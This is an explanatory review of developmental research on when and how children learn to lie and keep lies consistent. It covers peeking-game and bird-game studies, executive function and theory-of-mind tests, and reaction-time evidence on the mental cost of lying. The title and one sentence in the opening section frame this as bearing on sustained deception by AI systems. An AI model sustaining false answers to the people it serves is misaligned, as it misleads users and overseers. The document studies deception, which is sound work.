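# Executive function, working memory and children's skill at lying, and what they suggest about sustained deception by AI

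## How children's lies and executive functions are measured

Most children tell their first lies between the ages of two and three, which developmental psychologists regard as a normal part of growing up. These early lies are usually bare denials ("no, I didn't"). Most children can't keep a false story consistent when an adult asks further questions until some years later. Psychologists have tried to explain this delay mainly through executive function, the set of mental processes that keep thought and action directed at a goal, and theory of mind, the ability to understand that other people's desires, knowledge and beliefs may differ from one's own. Similarly, an AI system that can produce one false answer may still fail to keep it consistent over a long conversation.

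Nearly all the evidence on children comes from a few games and short tests. The procedures matter because researchers do not always mean the same thing by "lied" or "has good inhibitory control".

### What counts as a lie

Ahern, Lyon and Quas (2011), in *Young Children's Emerging Ability to Make False Statements*, define a lie as a statement that the speaker knows is false and makes in order to deceive someone. A child can say something false without intending the listener to believe it. Keeping up a lie under questioning takes further skill, because every new answer has to agree with the earlier ones.

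Children use "no" to express what they want before they use it to deny a fact, so a two-year-old who says "no" to "Did you peek?" may mean something closer to "I wish I hadn't". Ahern and colleagues therefore designed a game that involved no deception. They told 158 children, aged about two and a half to five and a half, always to say that they had a bird, and rewarded them with coins for saying so. Then they showed the children pictures of fish and asked about the outcome ("Do you win?"), asked yes-or-no questions about the picture ("Do you have a fish?"), and asked one open question ("What do you have?").

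Children under about three years and seven months gave the answer that fitted the false claim 67% of the time on the outcome questions, 53% on the yes-or-no questions about the picture, which is no better than guessing, and 35% on the open question. In the next age group, up to four and a half, children did so 83%, 79% and 73% of the time. Only one of the 41 youngest children and 31% of the middle group got every question right. Even in the oldest group, half the children made at least one mistake, although an adult had supplied the false story and was rewarding them for telling it. Some of the youngest may not have understood the game, but the age difference on the picture questions and the open question remained when the researchers looked only at children who answered correctly about real birds.

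### The peeking game

Researchers usually study real lies with the peeking game, or temptation resistance paradigm. *Moral Stories Can Promote Honesty in Chinese Young Children* describes a typical version. A child sits with her back to a table and guesses what toy is on it from a sound, such as a meow for a toy cat or a woof for a toy dog. Three right guesses win a prize. Before the third guess, the experimenter says that she has to fetch a storybook and tells the child not to look round. The experimenter puts a new toy on the table, plays unrelated music, and leaves. A hidden camera records what the child does. After a minute, the experimenter returns and quickly covers the toy with a cloth.

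Because the music is unrelated to the toy, a child who has not looked has almost no way of knowing what the toy is. A correct answer later is therefore strong evidence that the child looked.

*Why be Skeptical?* (2014) quotes the 2013 procedure of Evans and Lee, who then asked the child, "did you turn around and peek at the toy?" If the camera caught her peeking and she says "no", that is the initial denial. Next they asked, "What do you think it is?" This question tests lie maintenance, or keeping later answers consistent with the denial. A child who names the toy reveals what she claims not to know, while one who says "I don't know" or guesses some other toy does not. Researchers call avoiding such slips "semantic leakage control".

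Philip Trum's profile of the psychologist Victoria Talwar gives an example of a failed lie. The child denies having looked, then says that the toy is "a red doggie" and, when the adult asks why, explains, "Because I saw it!" The colour alone would have revealed that the child had looked. If the child had said "a drum, because of the music", neither answer would have contradicted the denial. "I don't know" also counts as successful concealment, even if the child is shy rather than cunning.

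Even the opening question is unreliable with very young children. *Peeking and lying in the temptation resistance paradigm in 2.5-year-olds* (Białecka-Pikul, Białek and colleagues, 2022) describes a version of the game played with 252 Polish toddlers, 89 of whom peeked. The paper counts 24 of the peekers (27%) as having lied, but only 12 of those said "no" to "Did you peek?" The other 12 stayed silent and then, when the researcher asked what was in the box, did not name the toy bear they had seen. The 27% is a share of all 89 peekers, including 28 who were never asked whether they had peeked because they had left the bear in plain view. Among the 61 who were asked, the share is 39%.

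A bigger problem for the method is that 65 of the 163 toddlers who had not peeked said that they had. The researchers attribute this to a "yes" bias, a habit of agreeing with whatever an adult asks. Earlier studies at this age had little chance of noticing it, because so few children resisted peeking (13 out of 65 in Evans and Lee's sample). If two in five toddlers who didn't peek say that they did, a "yes" from one who did peek is poor evidence of honesty, and a "no" is hard to interpret too. Białecka-Pikul and colleagues conclude that most denials at this age are probably "pseudo-lies", a term from 1909 for false statements that a child makes on impulse or from wishful thinking.

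### Rough ages

With that caution, results from the peeking game are fairly consistent. According to the studies that Białecka-Pikul and colleagues review, among children who peek, 20–30% of two-year-olds, about 50–60% of four-year-olds and more than 80% of those over five deny it. Children learn to keep their other answers consistent with the denial later. In *It takes one to know one*, Yeter, Kooi and colleagues note that deniers under five often give themselves away by naming the toy, and they put reliable control of this leakage at about six. According to Trum's account of Talwar's work, children struggle to sustain the lie until about seven. In Ahern and colleagues' bird game, the first children could maintain a false claim across different questions soon after three and a half, but an adult had supplied the claim.

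Parents report deception much earlier than any of this. Hoicka, Prouten and Matthews (2026), in *The early deception survey (EDS)*, estimate from parents' answers that a quarter of children practise some form of deception by 10 months, half by 16 months and nearly all by 38 months. The survey covers 16 types of deception, many of which need few or no words. The University of Bristol's *Research shows some babies can grasp art of deception* mentions two-year-olds who pretend not to hear that it is time to tidy up, or who shake their heads when a parent asks whether they ate the chocolate. By three, a child may claim that a ghost ate it. Hoicka and colleagues found no relation between the survey and laboratory deception tasks in a sample of 85. Parents and experimenters seem to be counting different things, so an age from one kind of study should not be applied to the other.

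### Lying for a prize and lying to be kind

In the hide-and-seek game, children lie to win something rather than to cover up a misdeed, as they do in the peeking game. Zhao, Shang and colleagues (2021), in *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function*, had children hide a sticker under one of two cups while the experimenter's eyes were shut. The experimenter then asked where it was and always looked under the cup the child indicated. A child who pointed to the wrong cup kept the sticker. Over ten rounds, this gives a score from 0 to 10.

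The average score rose from 4.55, when the children were just under four, to 8.43 about eight months later. At the start, the scores were spread nearly as widely as a ten-point scale allows (a standard deviation of 4.56), so most children must have lied almost every time or almost never. The game has no follow-up questions, so it tests whether a child can mislead someone repeatedly, but not whether she can defend a lie when questioned.

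Researchers like this game partly because lying seems to be within the rules, so a child who tells the truth is presumably unable to lie. Tan, Ding and Heyman tested that assumption in *The Permission Paradox* (2026) with 279 Singaporean children aged three to six. They told some of the children that wrong answers were allowed, and expected them to lie more. Hedrih (2026), in *Children are less likely to use deception after being given permission*, reports that these children lied less. The effect appeared in the first of three studies and in the third, which was preregistered. In the second, it appeared only after the researchers adjusted for how often each child had lied in practice rounds. Perhaps the instruction reminded children that lying is usually bad. Another explanation, which Hedrih suggests, is that children took it as a warning that their opponent would expect a lie. If the first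 explanation is right, a low score can reflect reluctance to lie as well as inability.

The disappointing-gift task measures polite lies, which are prosocial, meaning that people tell them for someone else's benefit. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Advanced theory of mind and children's prosocial lie-telling in middle childhood*, asked nine- and ten-year-olds to rank some possible presents, including a garbage bag and a piece of crumpled paper. An adult later gave each child one of the unappealing ones, said that she had chosen it personally, and asked how the child liked it. The polite lie is "Yes, I like it." A different adult then asked the same question in private to check that the child did not actually want the gift. Children who tell the lie also have to answer questions such as "What do you like about your gift?"

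When children who say they like a present are asked why, "I don't know" counts as a failure to maintain the lie, whereas in the peeking game the same answer counts as a success. Both rules are reasonable, since someone who likes a present can usually say why, and someone who never saw a toy cannot say what it is. But "maintained the lie" therefore refers to inventing a reason in the present studies and feigning ignorance in the peeking studies, and inventing a reason is presumably harder.

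### Tests of executive function

The three main parts of executive function are inhibitory control, working memory and flexible switching between rules or tasks. Planning, which means working out a sequence of steps before acting, builds on these.

Inhibitory control is the ability to hold back a strong or automatic response in favour of another. In the day–night task, a child has to say "night" to a picture of the sun and "day" to a picture of the moon. This is hard because the child has to hold back the obvious word, and Ahern and colleagues note that children do not perform near-perfectly until about six. Toddlers need a simpler test. Białecka-Pikul and colleagues put a crisp under a transparent cup in front of one-and-a-half- and two-year-olds, asked them to wait, and timed how long they waited. Both are called tests of inhibitory control, but waiting for a snack requires only that a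 child do nothing. The day–night task also draws on working memory, because the child has to remember a rule and produce a competing answer.

Working memory is the ability to hold information in mind for a short time while using or updating it. In the standard test, backward digit span, the child hears "3, 8, 5" and has to answer "5, 8, 3". Repeating the digits in order mostly takes storage, while reversing them means reordering the list while remembering it. Zhao and colleagues gave both versions and added up the correct trials. Gao and colleagues asked only for repetition, so their "working memory" score is closer to a measure of storage.

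*The Development of Lie-telling* (Williams, 2015) measured planning in children aged two and a half to three and a half with a puzzle called the Kitten Delivery task. A better-known planning puzzle is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. If two discs start on the left-hand peg and have to end up on the right-hand one, the child must first move the small disc to the middle peg to free the large one, even though the small disc also has to end up on the right. A child who just moves whatever she can towards the goal will put the small disc on the right-hand peg and block the large one.

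### Tests of belief understanding

Psychologists usually test theory of mind with stories about someone who is mistaken. Yeter and colleagues used one about a brother and sister, Kevin and Marieke. Kevin puts his chocolate in a drawer and leaves. Marieke moves it to the toy box, and Kevin sees her through the window, but she does not see him. Later, while both children are out of the room, their mother finds the chocolate and moves it to the TV stand.

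The first-order false-belief question is where Kevin will look for the chocolate. The correct answer is the toy box, because that is where he last saw it go. This question is about what someone believes about the world, and the child has to set aside her own knowledge that the chocolate is in the TV stand. The second-order question is where Marieke thinks Kevin will look, which is about what someone believes about another person's belief. The correct answer is the drawer, because Marieke doesn't know that Kevin was watching.

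Children begin to pass first-order questions at around four or five and second-order questions somewhere between five and nine. In Yeter and colleagues' sample of 128 children, aged 4 to 14, 88% answered the question about Kevin correctly and 81% the question about Marieke. Because a child can guess a location, the researchers also asked for reasons. 84% gave both a right answer and a sound reason for the Kevin question, and 73% did for the Marieke question.

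### What a correlation says

Studies in this field mostly report the relationship between lying and test scores as a correlation coefficient, *r*, which ranges from −1 to 1. At 0, a straight-line trend doesn't help predict a child's score on one measure from their score on the other, and at 1 or −1 it predicts the score perfectly. Squaring *r* gives the share of the variation in one measure that is associated with variation in the other.

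When Zhao and colleagues first tested the children in their study, the correlation between lying and inhibitory control was −0.21. Children with better control lied more; the correlation is negative because a higher score on the computer test meant slower or less accurate responses. The square of 0.21 is about 0.04, so inhibitory control was associated with about 4% of the variation in lying. The correlation is adjusted for age and vocabulary. Without that adjustment it would mean little, because older children do better at nearly everything, and any two skills that grow with age will correlate. Correlations this small are typical of research on lying and executive function, though they are somewhat larger for lie maintenance than for initial denials. A correlation alone does not show whether better control makes children better liars, practice at lying improves their control, or something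 else drives both.

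## Why lying should take more mental work than telling the truth

To say which capacities a child needs for lying, psychologists need an account of what a liar must do that an honest speaker need not. Jeffrey Walczyk of Louisiana Tech University and collaborators developed the most detailed one, mainly to catch adult liars. *Cognitive mechanisms underlying lying to questions* (Walczyk, Roper and colleagues, 2003) proposed two central processes, deciding to lie and then constructing the lie. *Advancing Lie Detection by Inducing Cognitive Load on Liars* (Walczyk, Igou and colleagues, 2013) describes the full activation–decision–construction model, in which the liar retrieves the truth before doing either.

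### The steps of a lie

A child in the peeking game turns round and sees a toy drum. The experimenter then asks, "Did you peek?" The question brings the truth into her working memory, usually without effort, in a step called activation.

She then decides whether to lie. *A Review of Approaches to Detecting Malingering in Forensic Contexts* summarises a later version of the theory, in which the speaker roughly weighs the possible outcomes, combining how likely each seems with how much it matters to her. This takes theory of mind, because she has to guess why the adult is asking and whether the adult will believe a denial. If she decides to lie, she also needs inhibitory control to hold back the true answer. The idea that children weigh outcomes this way has only partial support. In *Utilizing the Activation-Decision-Construction-Action Theory to predict children's hypothetical decisions to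 deceive* (2021), the expected value of lying did not predict whether children would tell several kinds of lie, including lies that benefited themselves and harmed nobody.

Construction means building an answer that is consistent and fits what the listener knows. People prefer to alter a real memory. If they can't, they draw on general knowledge of how such events usually go, and as a last resort they assemble whatever comes to mind. Each fallback takes more effort and tends to produce a less plausible answer. Construction should draw on working memory, since the liar has to keep the truth, the false answer and anything she has already said in mind at once. It should also draw on theory of mind at two levels. The child needs a first-order idea of the false belief she wants to create ("she'll think I didn't look") and a second-order idea of what the adult expects from an honest child ("she'll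 think that someone who didn't look wouldn't know the toy"). The later version of the theory adds a fourth step, action, in which the speaker delivers the lie while trying to look honest.

Inventing an alibi takes much more work than a false denial, which can be a simple "no". In the peeking game, the theory therefore implies that the initial denial should depend mainly on inhibitory control, plus enough theory of mind to see that a denial might work. Maintaining the lie should depend more on working memory, planning and second-order belief understanding. When the experimenter asks what the toy might be, a child who peeked and saw a drum thinks of "drum" at once. She has to hold that answer back, remember that she has denied looking, and work out what a child who hadn't looked would say. Planning should help her if she expects the question.

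The order of difficulty in the bird game fits this theory reasonably well. Ahern and colleagues had predicted that order because a child can answer "Do you win?" without paying much attention to the falsehood, but has to produce the false word herself to answer "What do you have?" But the theory's predictions apply only to a child who wants to lie. A child who says "yes, I peeked" may have failed to hold back the truth, or may have decided to confess.

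### How much longer a lie takes

If lying involves extra steps, a false answer should take longer than a true one. *Lying Takes Time*, by Suchotzki, Verschuere and colleagues, pooled 114 studies with 3,307 participants. All the studies timed answers by computer and compared each person's lies with their own true answers. The most common method was the Sheffield lie test, in which a colour shown with each question tells participants whether to lie. Another was the concealed information test, in which participants deny recognising every item in a series, although they do recognise one.

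Lies took an average of 115 milliseconds longer than truthful answers in the 90 studies that reported times. The gap was 49 milliseconds in the concealed information test and 180 in the Sheffield lie test. The standardised effect was 1.26, or 1.05 after correcting for journals' preference for positive results. The corrected figure means that the average slowing was about as large as its standard deviation across people. If the slowing follows a bell curve, roughly 85% of participants would be slower when lying.

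The difference nearly disappears in interviews. In two earlier meta-analyses it was 0.02 and 0.13, neither distinguishable from zero. Suchotzki and colleagues point out that interviewers often used stopwatches, asked few questions and did not tell people to answer quickly. This may explain why they missed a delay of a tenth of a second, but a delay that small doesn't necessarily make anyone a worse liar. People can also hide the delay: in 17 studies where researchers taught participants how to beat the test, for instance by slowing down their truthful answers, the effect fell to 0.13.

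It's also debatable how much the Sheffield lie test has to do with lying. A participant who says on instruction that pigs can fly deceives nobody, and can work out the true answer and reverse it, much as in the day–night task. *Psychopathic Traits and Their Relationship with the Cognitive Costs and Compulsive Nature*, which reports the same slowing in offenders, notes that the instructions remove the decision to lie. Yes-or-no questions also require participants to invent very little. These studies best measure the extra mental work of replacing an obvious answer with another one, which is closer to initial denial than to lie maintenance.

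In *Telling Lies*, Williams, Bott and colleagues (2013) tried to isolate the step of constructing a lie. They showed 36 students coloured squares and told them to name either the true colour or a false one. When the squares came in two colours, there was only one possible lie, and lies took 53 milliseconds longer than truths. With three colours, there were two possible lies, and the gap grew to 129 milliseconds. The extra option slowed the lies but not the truths. If choosing between two colour names takes measurable time, inventing a reason or an alibi should take much more.

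The time it takes to decide to lie is harder to measure. Walczyk and colleagues (2003) randomly assigned 121 adults to tell the truth, to lie, or to lie when a question touched on something sensitive, and found that the decision added time on open-ended questions. Williams and colleagues object that people in such experiments may spend the extra time judging whether a question is embarrassing. In two of their own experiments, participants sometimes chose for themselves whether to lie before they saw the square. Free choice shrank the gap in response time between lies and truths from 64 milliseconds to 3 in one experiment and from 94 to 62 in the other. It should have widened the gap if people tell the truth by default and only lies need a decision. Williams and colleagues suggest that someone who has just considered lying has to suppress the lie before telling the truth.

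The evidence for inhibition is weaker than one might expect. Suchotzki and colleagues conclude that true and false answers compete, but that researchers have not settled whether liars actively suppress the truth. *Suppressing the truth as a mechanism of deception* (2015) describes a test based on the idea that, if liars do suppress the truth, the gap in response time between lies and truths should stop growing among a person's slower answers. The researchers found this only in participants whose gap was small to begin with. They took the small gap as a sign of good inhibition, which is close to circular reasoning. If lying uses more mental capacity, a demanding second task should also hurt lies more than truths, but in *Both High Cognitive Load and Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation* high load made the two kinds of response more similar.

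### Lying from six to seventy-seven

Inhibitory control improves during childhood and declines later in life, so if lying depends on it, skill at lying should rise and fall too. Debey, De Schryver and colleagues (2015), in *From junior to senior Pinocchio*, tested this with 1,005 visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam. The visitors took a Sheffield lie test with easy questions such as "Is grass green?" They also took a stop-signal task, in which they pressed a key for X or O but had to hold back if they heard a tone. The task gives an estimate of how long a person needs to stop a response. These are the averages after exclusions:

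| Age | Errors when truthful | Errors when lying | Extra time to lie | Time to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6–8 | 15.0% | 20.2% | 135 ms | 299 ms |
| 9–12 | 11.6% | 16.9% | 133 ms | 257 ms |
| 13–17 | 10.8% | 14.6% | 138 ms | 229 ms |
| 18–29 | 6.0% | 8.6% | 146 ms | 196 ms |
| 30–44 | 5.0% | 9.0% | 278 ms | 203 ms |
| 45–59 | 5.8% | 10.4% | 307 ms | 211 ms |
| 60–77 | 6.6% | 12.7% | 332 ms | 215 ms |

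Lying was harder than telling the truth at every age. Errors followed the predicted curve, with young adults doing best, but response times did not. The extra time needed to lie was about the same from age six to twenty-nine and nearly doubled in the next age group, although the time needed to stop a response hardly changed. Debey and colleagues suspect that the children answered too erratically to show how much extra time lying really took them, perhaps because they were bored and wanted to see the rest of the museum.

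Individual scores are more damaging to the theory. People who took longer to stop made slightly more errors when lying (a correlation of 0.08), but they also lied slightly faster (−0.09). Stopping ability accounts for less than 1% of the variation in either measure. One problem is that the stop-signal measure was unreliable, which would shrink any real association. Debey and colleagues also suggest that cancelling a movement is a different skill from resisting a rival answer. Some earlier studies did find that lying correlated with performance on the Stroop task, which tests resistance to a rival answer by having people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. Debey and colleagues may be right, but then the theory is about only one kind of inhibitory control. A more direct test is to change how hard it is to mislead someone, as one experiment with three-year-olds did.

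### Practice and rehearsal

Rehearsing a particular lie seems to make it easier. Walczyk and colleagues extended their model to include rehearsed lies, where the liar remembers to lie instead of deciding to, and recalls an answer instead of constructing one. Williams and colleagues cite two reviews in which liars took reliably longer to respond only when they had no chance to prepare. General practice appears to help less. *Practice Effects Workload and Reaction Time* reports a three-session experiment in which lies remained slower than truths by a constant amount. Suchotzki and colleagues likewise found no relation between the number of trials in a study and the size of this gap. These results would be consistent if having the specific answer ready helps and general experience of lying does little.

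In the museum study, Debey and colleagues asked visitors how many lies they had told in the past 24 hours. Those who reported more lied only slightly faster on the test (−0.10). Practice might explain this, or people who find lying easy may lie more often.

Rehearsing helps a liar only with the questions they expected. *A Review of Approaches to Detecting Malingering in Forensic Contexts* describes an experiment in which pairs of people claimed to have had lunch together, though some were lying. All the pairs had time to prepare. The interviewer then asked questions such as "Who sat closest to the door?", and observers could identify the liars better than chance from mismatches between partners' answers. The liars' difficulty was partly in coordinating with a partner, which a child in the peeking game does not have to do. A closer parallel is a study in which people watched films of real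 crimes and then told the truth, lied without preparation or lied after rehearsing. The truthful witnesses generally gave the fewest inconsistent answers.

### Does better executive function make people more credible?

A slow lie can still be convincing, so Sarzyńska-Wawer, Hanusz and colleagues measured credibility directly in *Are Intelligent People Better Liars?* (2023). They asked 400 Polish adults to argue for their real view on a controversial topic, such as compulsory vaccination, and for the opposite view. Each participant argued both sides once aloud, without preparation, and once in writing. Three people read each written statement or transcript and judged whether it was sincere. The participants also took tests of working memory, task switching, verbal fluency and fluid intelligence, which is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

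Only fluid intelligence predicted how credible the spoken lies were, and it explained about 3% of the variation. Working memory, switching and fluency did not improve the prediction. No test predicted the credibility of the written lies, which participants had time to plan and revise. Earlier results are mixed. Sarzyńska-Wawer and colleagues mention one study in which people with better working memory seemed more credible, and another, with 55 participants, in which intelligence was unrelated to the ability to fool others.

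The null result for executive function is fairly weak evidence against the theory. The judges identified 56% of the spoken lies and 50% of the written ones, which is close to guessing, so the credibility scores must have been very noisy. The researchers tested inhibition only indirectly, through misleading items in the working-memory task. They also didn't ask participants follow-up questions, and working memory should matter most when answering those. The positive result for intelligence is ambiguous. Statements that the judges believed, true or false, averaged about 270 words, compared with 170 for those they didn't believe, so intelligent people may just be better at arguing a case at length, whether or not they believe it.

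### Is the truth the default?

The theory assumes that the truth comes to mind first and that a liar has to replace it. *A Review of Approaches to Detecting Malingering in Forensic Contexts* attributes this to habit, since people usually lie only when honesty would stop them getting what they want, and so have more practice at telling the truth. But if habit is the reason, the first answer to come to mind is the one a person has practised most for that question, which may not be true.

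Walczyk and colleagues report that people have most difficulty lying about well-practised truths. Suchotzki and colleagues report that, in experiments with the Sheffield lie test, lying slows people's answers more when truthful answers outnumber lies. They also excluded from their meta-analysis a study that found a very large effect in the opposite direction, with truthful answers slower than lies. Its participants said "yes" on only one trial in ten, and this rare answer was slow even though it was always truthful.

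Someone who has told the same false alibi to ten people is in a similar position, because she has practised the false answer. According to *A Review of Approaches to Detecting Malingering in Forensic Contexts*, rehearsal can make lying take less effort than telling the truth. None of the 114 studies in the meta-analysis showed a significant effect in that direction, but laboratory participants don't have to maintain a lie for years.

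The claim that lying takes more work is harder to apply to habitual politeness. A person who answers "Fine, thanks" to "How are you?" on a bad day may never think of the truth, so she has nothing to hold back. She may also not intend to deceive anyone, in which case her answer isn't a lie by the usual definition. Temptation can also make lying the quick option. Suchotzki and colleagues cite experiments in which people cheated more for money when they were tired or hurried, and suggest that a strong motive makes it easier to decide to lie, but that constructing and telling the lie still takes effort.

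The same doubt applies to children. A boy whose parents have taught him to say that he loves every present may need inhibitory control to admit that he doesn't. He still has to construct an answer to "What do you like about it?", because habit doesn't supply one. A quick "no" to "Did you peek?" might also be a habit, or an impulse like the pseudo-lies of two-year-olds. If so, the children with the weakest inhibitory control should deny peeking most often, which is the opposite of what the activation–decision–construction model implies.

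## Inhibitory control and the first false denials

In the usual test of whether children can mislead someone by pointing, a child knows which of two closed boxes holds a prize. A competitor, such as a robber, asks where the prize is and keeps whatever is in the box the child points to. Białecka-Pikul and colleagues note that three-year-olds typically fail to send the competitor to the wrong box, while four-year-olds have no trouble doing so.

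Perhaps three-year-olds don't understand that people can hold false beliefs, so it doesn't occur to them to create one. Or perhaps they understand well enough but can't stop themselves from pointing at the prize. Children point at things that interest them from infancy, and pointing somewhere else goes against that habit. If habit is the problem, they should do better when they can mislead the competitor some other way.

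Carlson, Moses and Hix (1998) tested this in three studies in *The Role of Inhibitory Processes in Young Children's Difficulties with Deception*. Three-year-olds often deceived the other player when they could use a misleading picture or an arrow, but failed when they had to point with a finger. An arrow aimed at the empty box gives the other player the same wrong information as a finger does, so children who didn't understand that someone could be mistaken should have failed with both. The second study also ruled out the possibility that the children were too intimidated to deceive.

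This experiment is better evidence than a correlation between lying and inhibitory control. Children who do well on a test of inhibitory control may also talk earlier, pay more attention or be ahead in general, and researchers can adjust only for the differences they have measured. Here, the researchers set how much inhibition the task needed. A child's vocabulary doesn't change when she swaps her finger for an arrow, so if three-year-olds succeed only with the arrow, the reason must be something about pointing.

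The obstacle might not be inhibition, though. Pointing is closer to telling somebody something than turning an arrow is, so it may feel more like lying. A child might also aim the arrow at the empty box because she has noticed this saves the prize, without thinking about what the competitor believes. Even if inhibition is the obstacle, the experiment doesn't show that differences in inhibition explain why one three-year-old lies and another doesn't.

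Pointing at a box is also very different from saying "no" when an adult asks "Did you peek?" The difficulty isn't limited to pointing, though. Earlier experiments had found that three- and four-year-olds struggled with both spoken lies and misleading points about where a prize was, but were better at physically keeping a competitor away from it. This result doesn't show whether the children had trouble creating a false belief or holding back a true answer, because guarding a prize requires neither.

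### Toddlers who deny peeking

Evans and Lee (2013) used the peeking game to look for spontaneous lies in 41 two-year-olds and 24 three-year-olds. Because the children were so young, the experimenter stayed in the room and rummaged in a bin with her back turned. Eighty percent peeked. They seem to have known they weren't supposed to. According to the passages quoted in *Why be Skeptical?*, 45 of the 52 peekers were facing the right way again by the time she turned round.

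Of the children who peeked, 40% denied it. The share was between 25% and 33% in the younger age groups, but nine of the ten peekers aged 43 to 48 months lied. This looks like a sudden change in the fourth year, though with only ten children the true rate for that age could plausibly be anywhere above about 55%. Jarrett (2013) reports in *Lying is common at age two, becomes the norm by three* that 76% of the liars soon gave themselves away by naming the toy when the experimenter asked what it was.

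The children also took several tests of executive function. One was a toddler's version of the Stroop task, in which the child has to point to a small picture of a fruit and ignore a bigger one. Children who did well on it were more likely to deny peeking, even after the researchers controlled for age. Jarrett notes that the task requires some working memory as well as inhibition. The children also did a waiting task, in which they had to leave a gift bag alone while the experimenter fetched a bow. How well they waited did not predict whether they lied.

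Williams ran a similar study with 65 children for a doctoral thesis at McGill University. Fifty-eight of them peeked, on average after nine or ten seconds, and 17 of the 58 (29%) denied it. The abstract describes the children as two and a half to three and a half years old, but the method section gives their ages as 27 to 35 months. That second range is too narrow for age to explain much of the difference between the children who lied and those who didn't.

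To measure inhibition, Williams showed the children pictures of ten cartoon characters, including favourites such as Dora the Explorer, and asked them to whisper the names. Children scored three points for a whisper and none for a shout. The planning test was the Kitten Delivery task. Two buckets stood on opposite sides of the room, each with a kitten inside, and the mother cat sat beside one of them. The child had to bring her both kittens by the shortest route, which meant going to the far bucket first. A harder round added a third bucket. In the last two tests, children answered questions about first-order false beliefs, such as where a doll will look for a marble that somebody moved while she was away.

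| Average score | Peeked and denied it | Peeked and admitted it |
|---|---|---|
| Whispering (out of 30) | 26.6 | 19.3 |
| Planning (out of 2) | 1.04 | 0.44 |
| False belief (out of 2) | 0.43 | 0.42 |

The gap in whispering scores is what one would expect if a child has to hold back the truth to deny it. Whether a child lied or confessed accounted for about 11% of the variation in those scores, which is a lot for this field.

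The gap in planning was larger still (19%), and it's harder to explain. In Williams's description of Walczyk and colleagues' model, liars use planning to construct the false statement. But a bare "no" takes hardly any construction. Answering the follow-up questions takes more, but 11 of the 17 liars gave themselves away at that stage and the other six said nothing. Williams suggests that planning helps a child foresee what will happen if she confesses, which is possible. But the liars were also better at saying whether characters in short stories were lying. Children who are better at whispering, finding the shortest route and recognising lies may be more advanced all round, or more willing to follow an experimenter's instructions. The comparisons adjusted for age, but not for vocabulary or general ability.

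The theory-of-mind result is only weak evidence that early denials don't depend on theory of mind. Both groups averaged less than half a point out of two. Hardly any two-year-olds pass these tests, so the groups' scores couldn't have differed much even if the liars understood other people slightly better.

Other studies have found the same link with inhibition. Białecka-Pikul and colleagues cite a study by Karissa Leduc and others in which children of around three who were better at whispering were more likely to lie. Leduc also worked on the Williams study, so the study isn't a fully independent replication. Talwar and Lee (2008) found that liars aged three to eight did better on a test of inhibitory control than children who confessed.

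### Is an early "no" a lie or a wish?

These studies treat a false "no" as a lie, but Ahern and colleagues suspect that it often means "I wish I hadn't". On their account, the child remembers that she peeked, but she isn't paying attention to the facts when she answers and hasn't decided to deceive anyone.

Ahern and colleagues expect children to give wish-based answers when a question is about whether something is desirable, when the child can answer by accepting or rejecting what the adult has said, and when she can't see the truth for herself. "Did you peek?" is a yes-or-no question about a past event, and the adult has made clear which answer she wants. In one earlier experiment, 85% of three-year-olds told an adult with an ugly mark on her nose that she looked okay for a photograph. Ahern and colleagues suspect that many of these children would have answered honestly if she had asked,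 "Do I have a red spot on my nose?"

An experiment by Polak and Harris (1999) shows how hard it is to tell a wish from a lie. They told some children that they could touch a toy guitar and others that they mustn't, then left them alone with it. All the children with permission admitted touching it, while many of those who touched it without permission denied it. The deniers therefore probably hadn't just forgotten. Williams takes the result as a sign that young children hold back the truth when it suits them. But the denials could also express a wish not to have touched the guitar, which the children with permission had no reason to feel, so Ahern and colleagues can explain the same result without any intention to deceive.

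The bird game was meant to get round this problem. The child had to say that she had a bird while looking at a fish, so it was hard for her not to notice the truth. This table gives the average score for each type of question, with the share of children who got every question of that type right in brackets:

| Question | Youngest (about 2½ to 3½) | Middle (about 3½ to 4½) | Oldest (about 4½ to 5½) |
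|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you win/lose?" | 67% (29%) | 83% (54%) | 84% (63%) |
| "Do you have a bird/fish?" | 53% (2%) | 79% (47%) | 85% (63%) |
| "What do you have?" | 35% (17%) | 73% (55%) | 87% (78%) |

The youngest children did best on the question about winning, which they could get right just by saying what they wanted. On the six yes-or-no questions about the animal, 2% got every answer right, close to the roughly one in 64 who would do so by guessing. A child who said "yes" to everything would get exactly half of them right. Many of the youngest had this habit. When the experimenter asked whether they had a cow, they correctly said "no" only about half the time.

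Ahern and colleagues also divided the children from about age three into three-month age bands. Children from three years one month to three years three months weren't above chance on any question. Those in the next band could reliably say that they had won, and those in the band after that could also answer the yes-or-no questions about the animal. Children got the open question right more than half the time only in the months before their fourth birthday. Each band had only 13 to 20 children, so the exact ages are rough, but the researchers had predicted the order.

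All the children in Williams's study were under three. If children of that age can't reliably say "no" when an adult asks whether a picture of a fish is a fish, it's doubtful that they are deliberately making a false claim when they say "no" about peeking. But the bird game may be harder for reasons that have little to do with lying. The children had to learn an odd rule and switch between "yes" and "no", and they weren't trying to get out of trouble.

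If inhibition matters for saying false things, it should matter in the bird game. Children have spent years learning to call a fish a fish, and in the game they must hold that word back, much as they hold back the obvious word in the day–night task. The 158 children also took the day–night task, but Williams, Ahern and Lyon (2019), in *The Relation Between Young Children's False Statements and Response Latency, Executive Functioning*, found no relation between performance on the two tasks.

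This is some evidence against the idea that inhibitory control determines whether young children can say something false. One possible explanation is that a child can have the false word ready in the bird game, where it is always "bird", whereas the day–night task makes her choose between two wrong words each time. The tests may also have been too noisy to show a modest link. The children did seem to find false answers harder. They took longer to answer about fish than about birds, and longer to make false statements than true ones, especially on the open question. When they had to say falsely whether they had won, the older children slowed down but the younger ones didn't. Williams, Ahern and Lyon take this as a sign that the younger ones were impulsively saying what they wanted.

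Children who were better at labelling other people's statements as true or false were also better at making false statements, just as the liars in the thesis were better at recognising lies. Knowing what makes a statement false may help a child make one on purpose. Alternatively, both tasks may be easier for children with better language skills.

However, the wish explanation is hard to reconcile with the results from the peeking game. It implies that children with poor inhibition should deny peeking most often, but Evans and Lee, Leduc, and Williams all found the opposite. So impulsive wishing can't fully explain the denials, unless something else makes children with poor inhibition admit to peeking.

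### Only children who peek can lie about it

To lie in the peeking game, a child must first be impulsive enough to look at the toy. If lying depends on inhibition, she must then be controlled enough, a minute later, to hide that she looked. Białecka-Pikul and colleagues thought this combination was implausible in toddlers. They followed a group of Polish children from the age of one and a half, so they had measures of the children's inhibition both at the age when they played the game and earlier.

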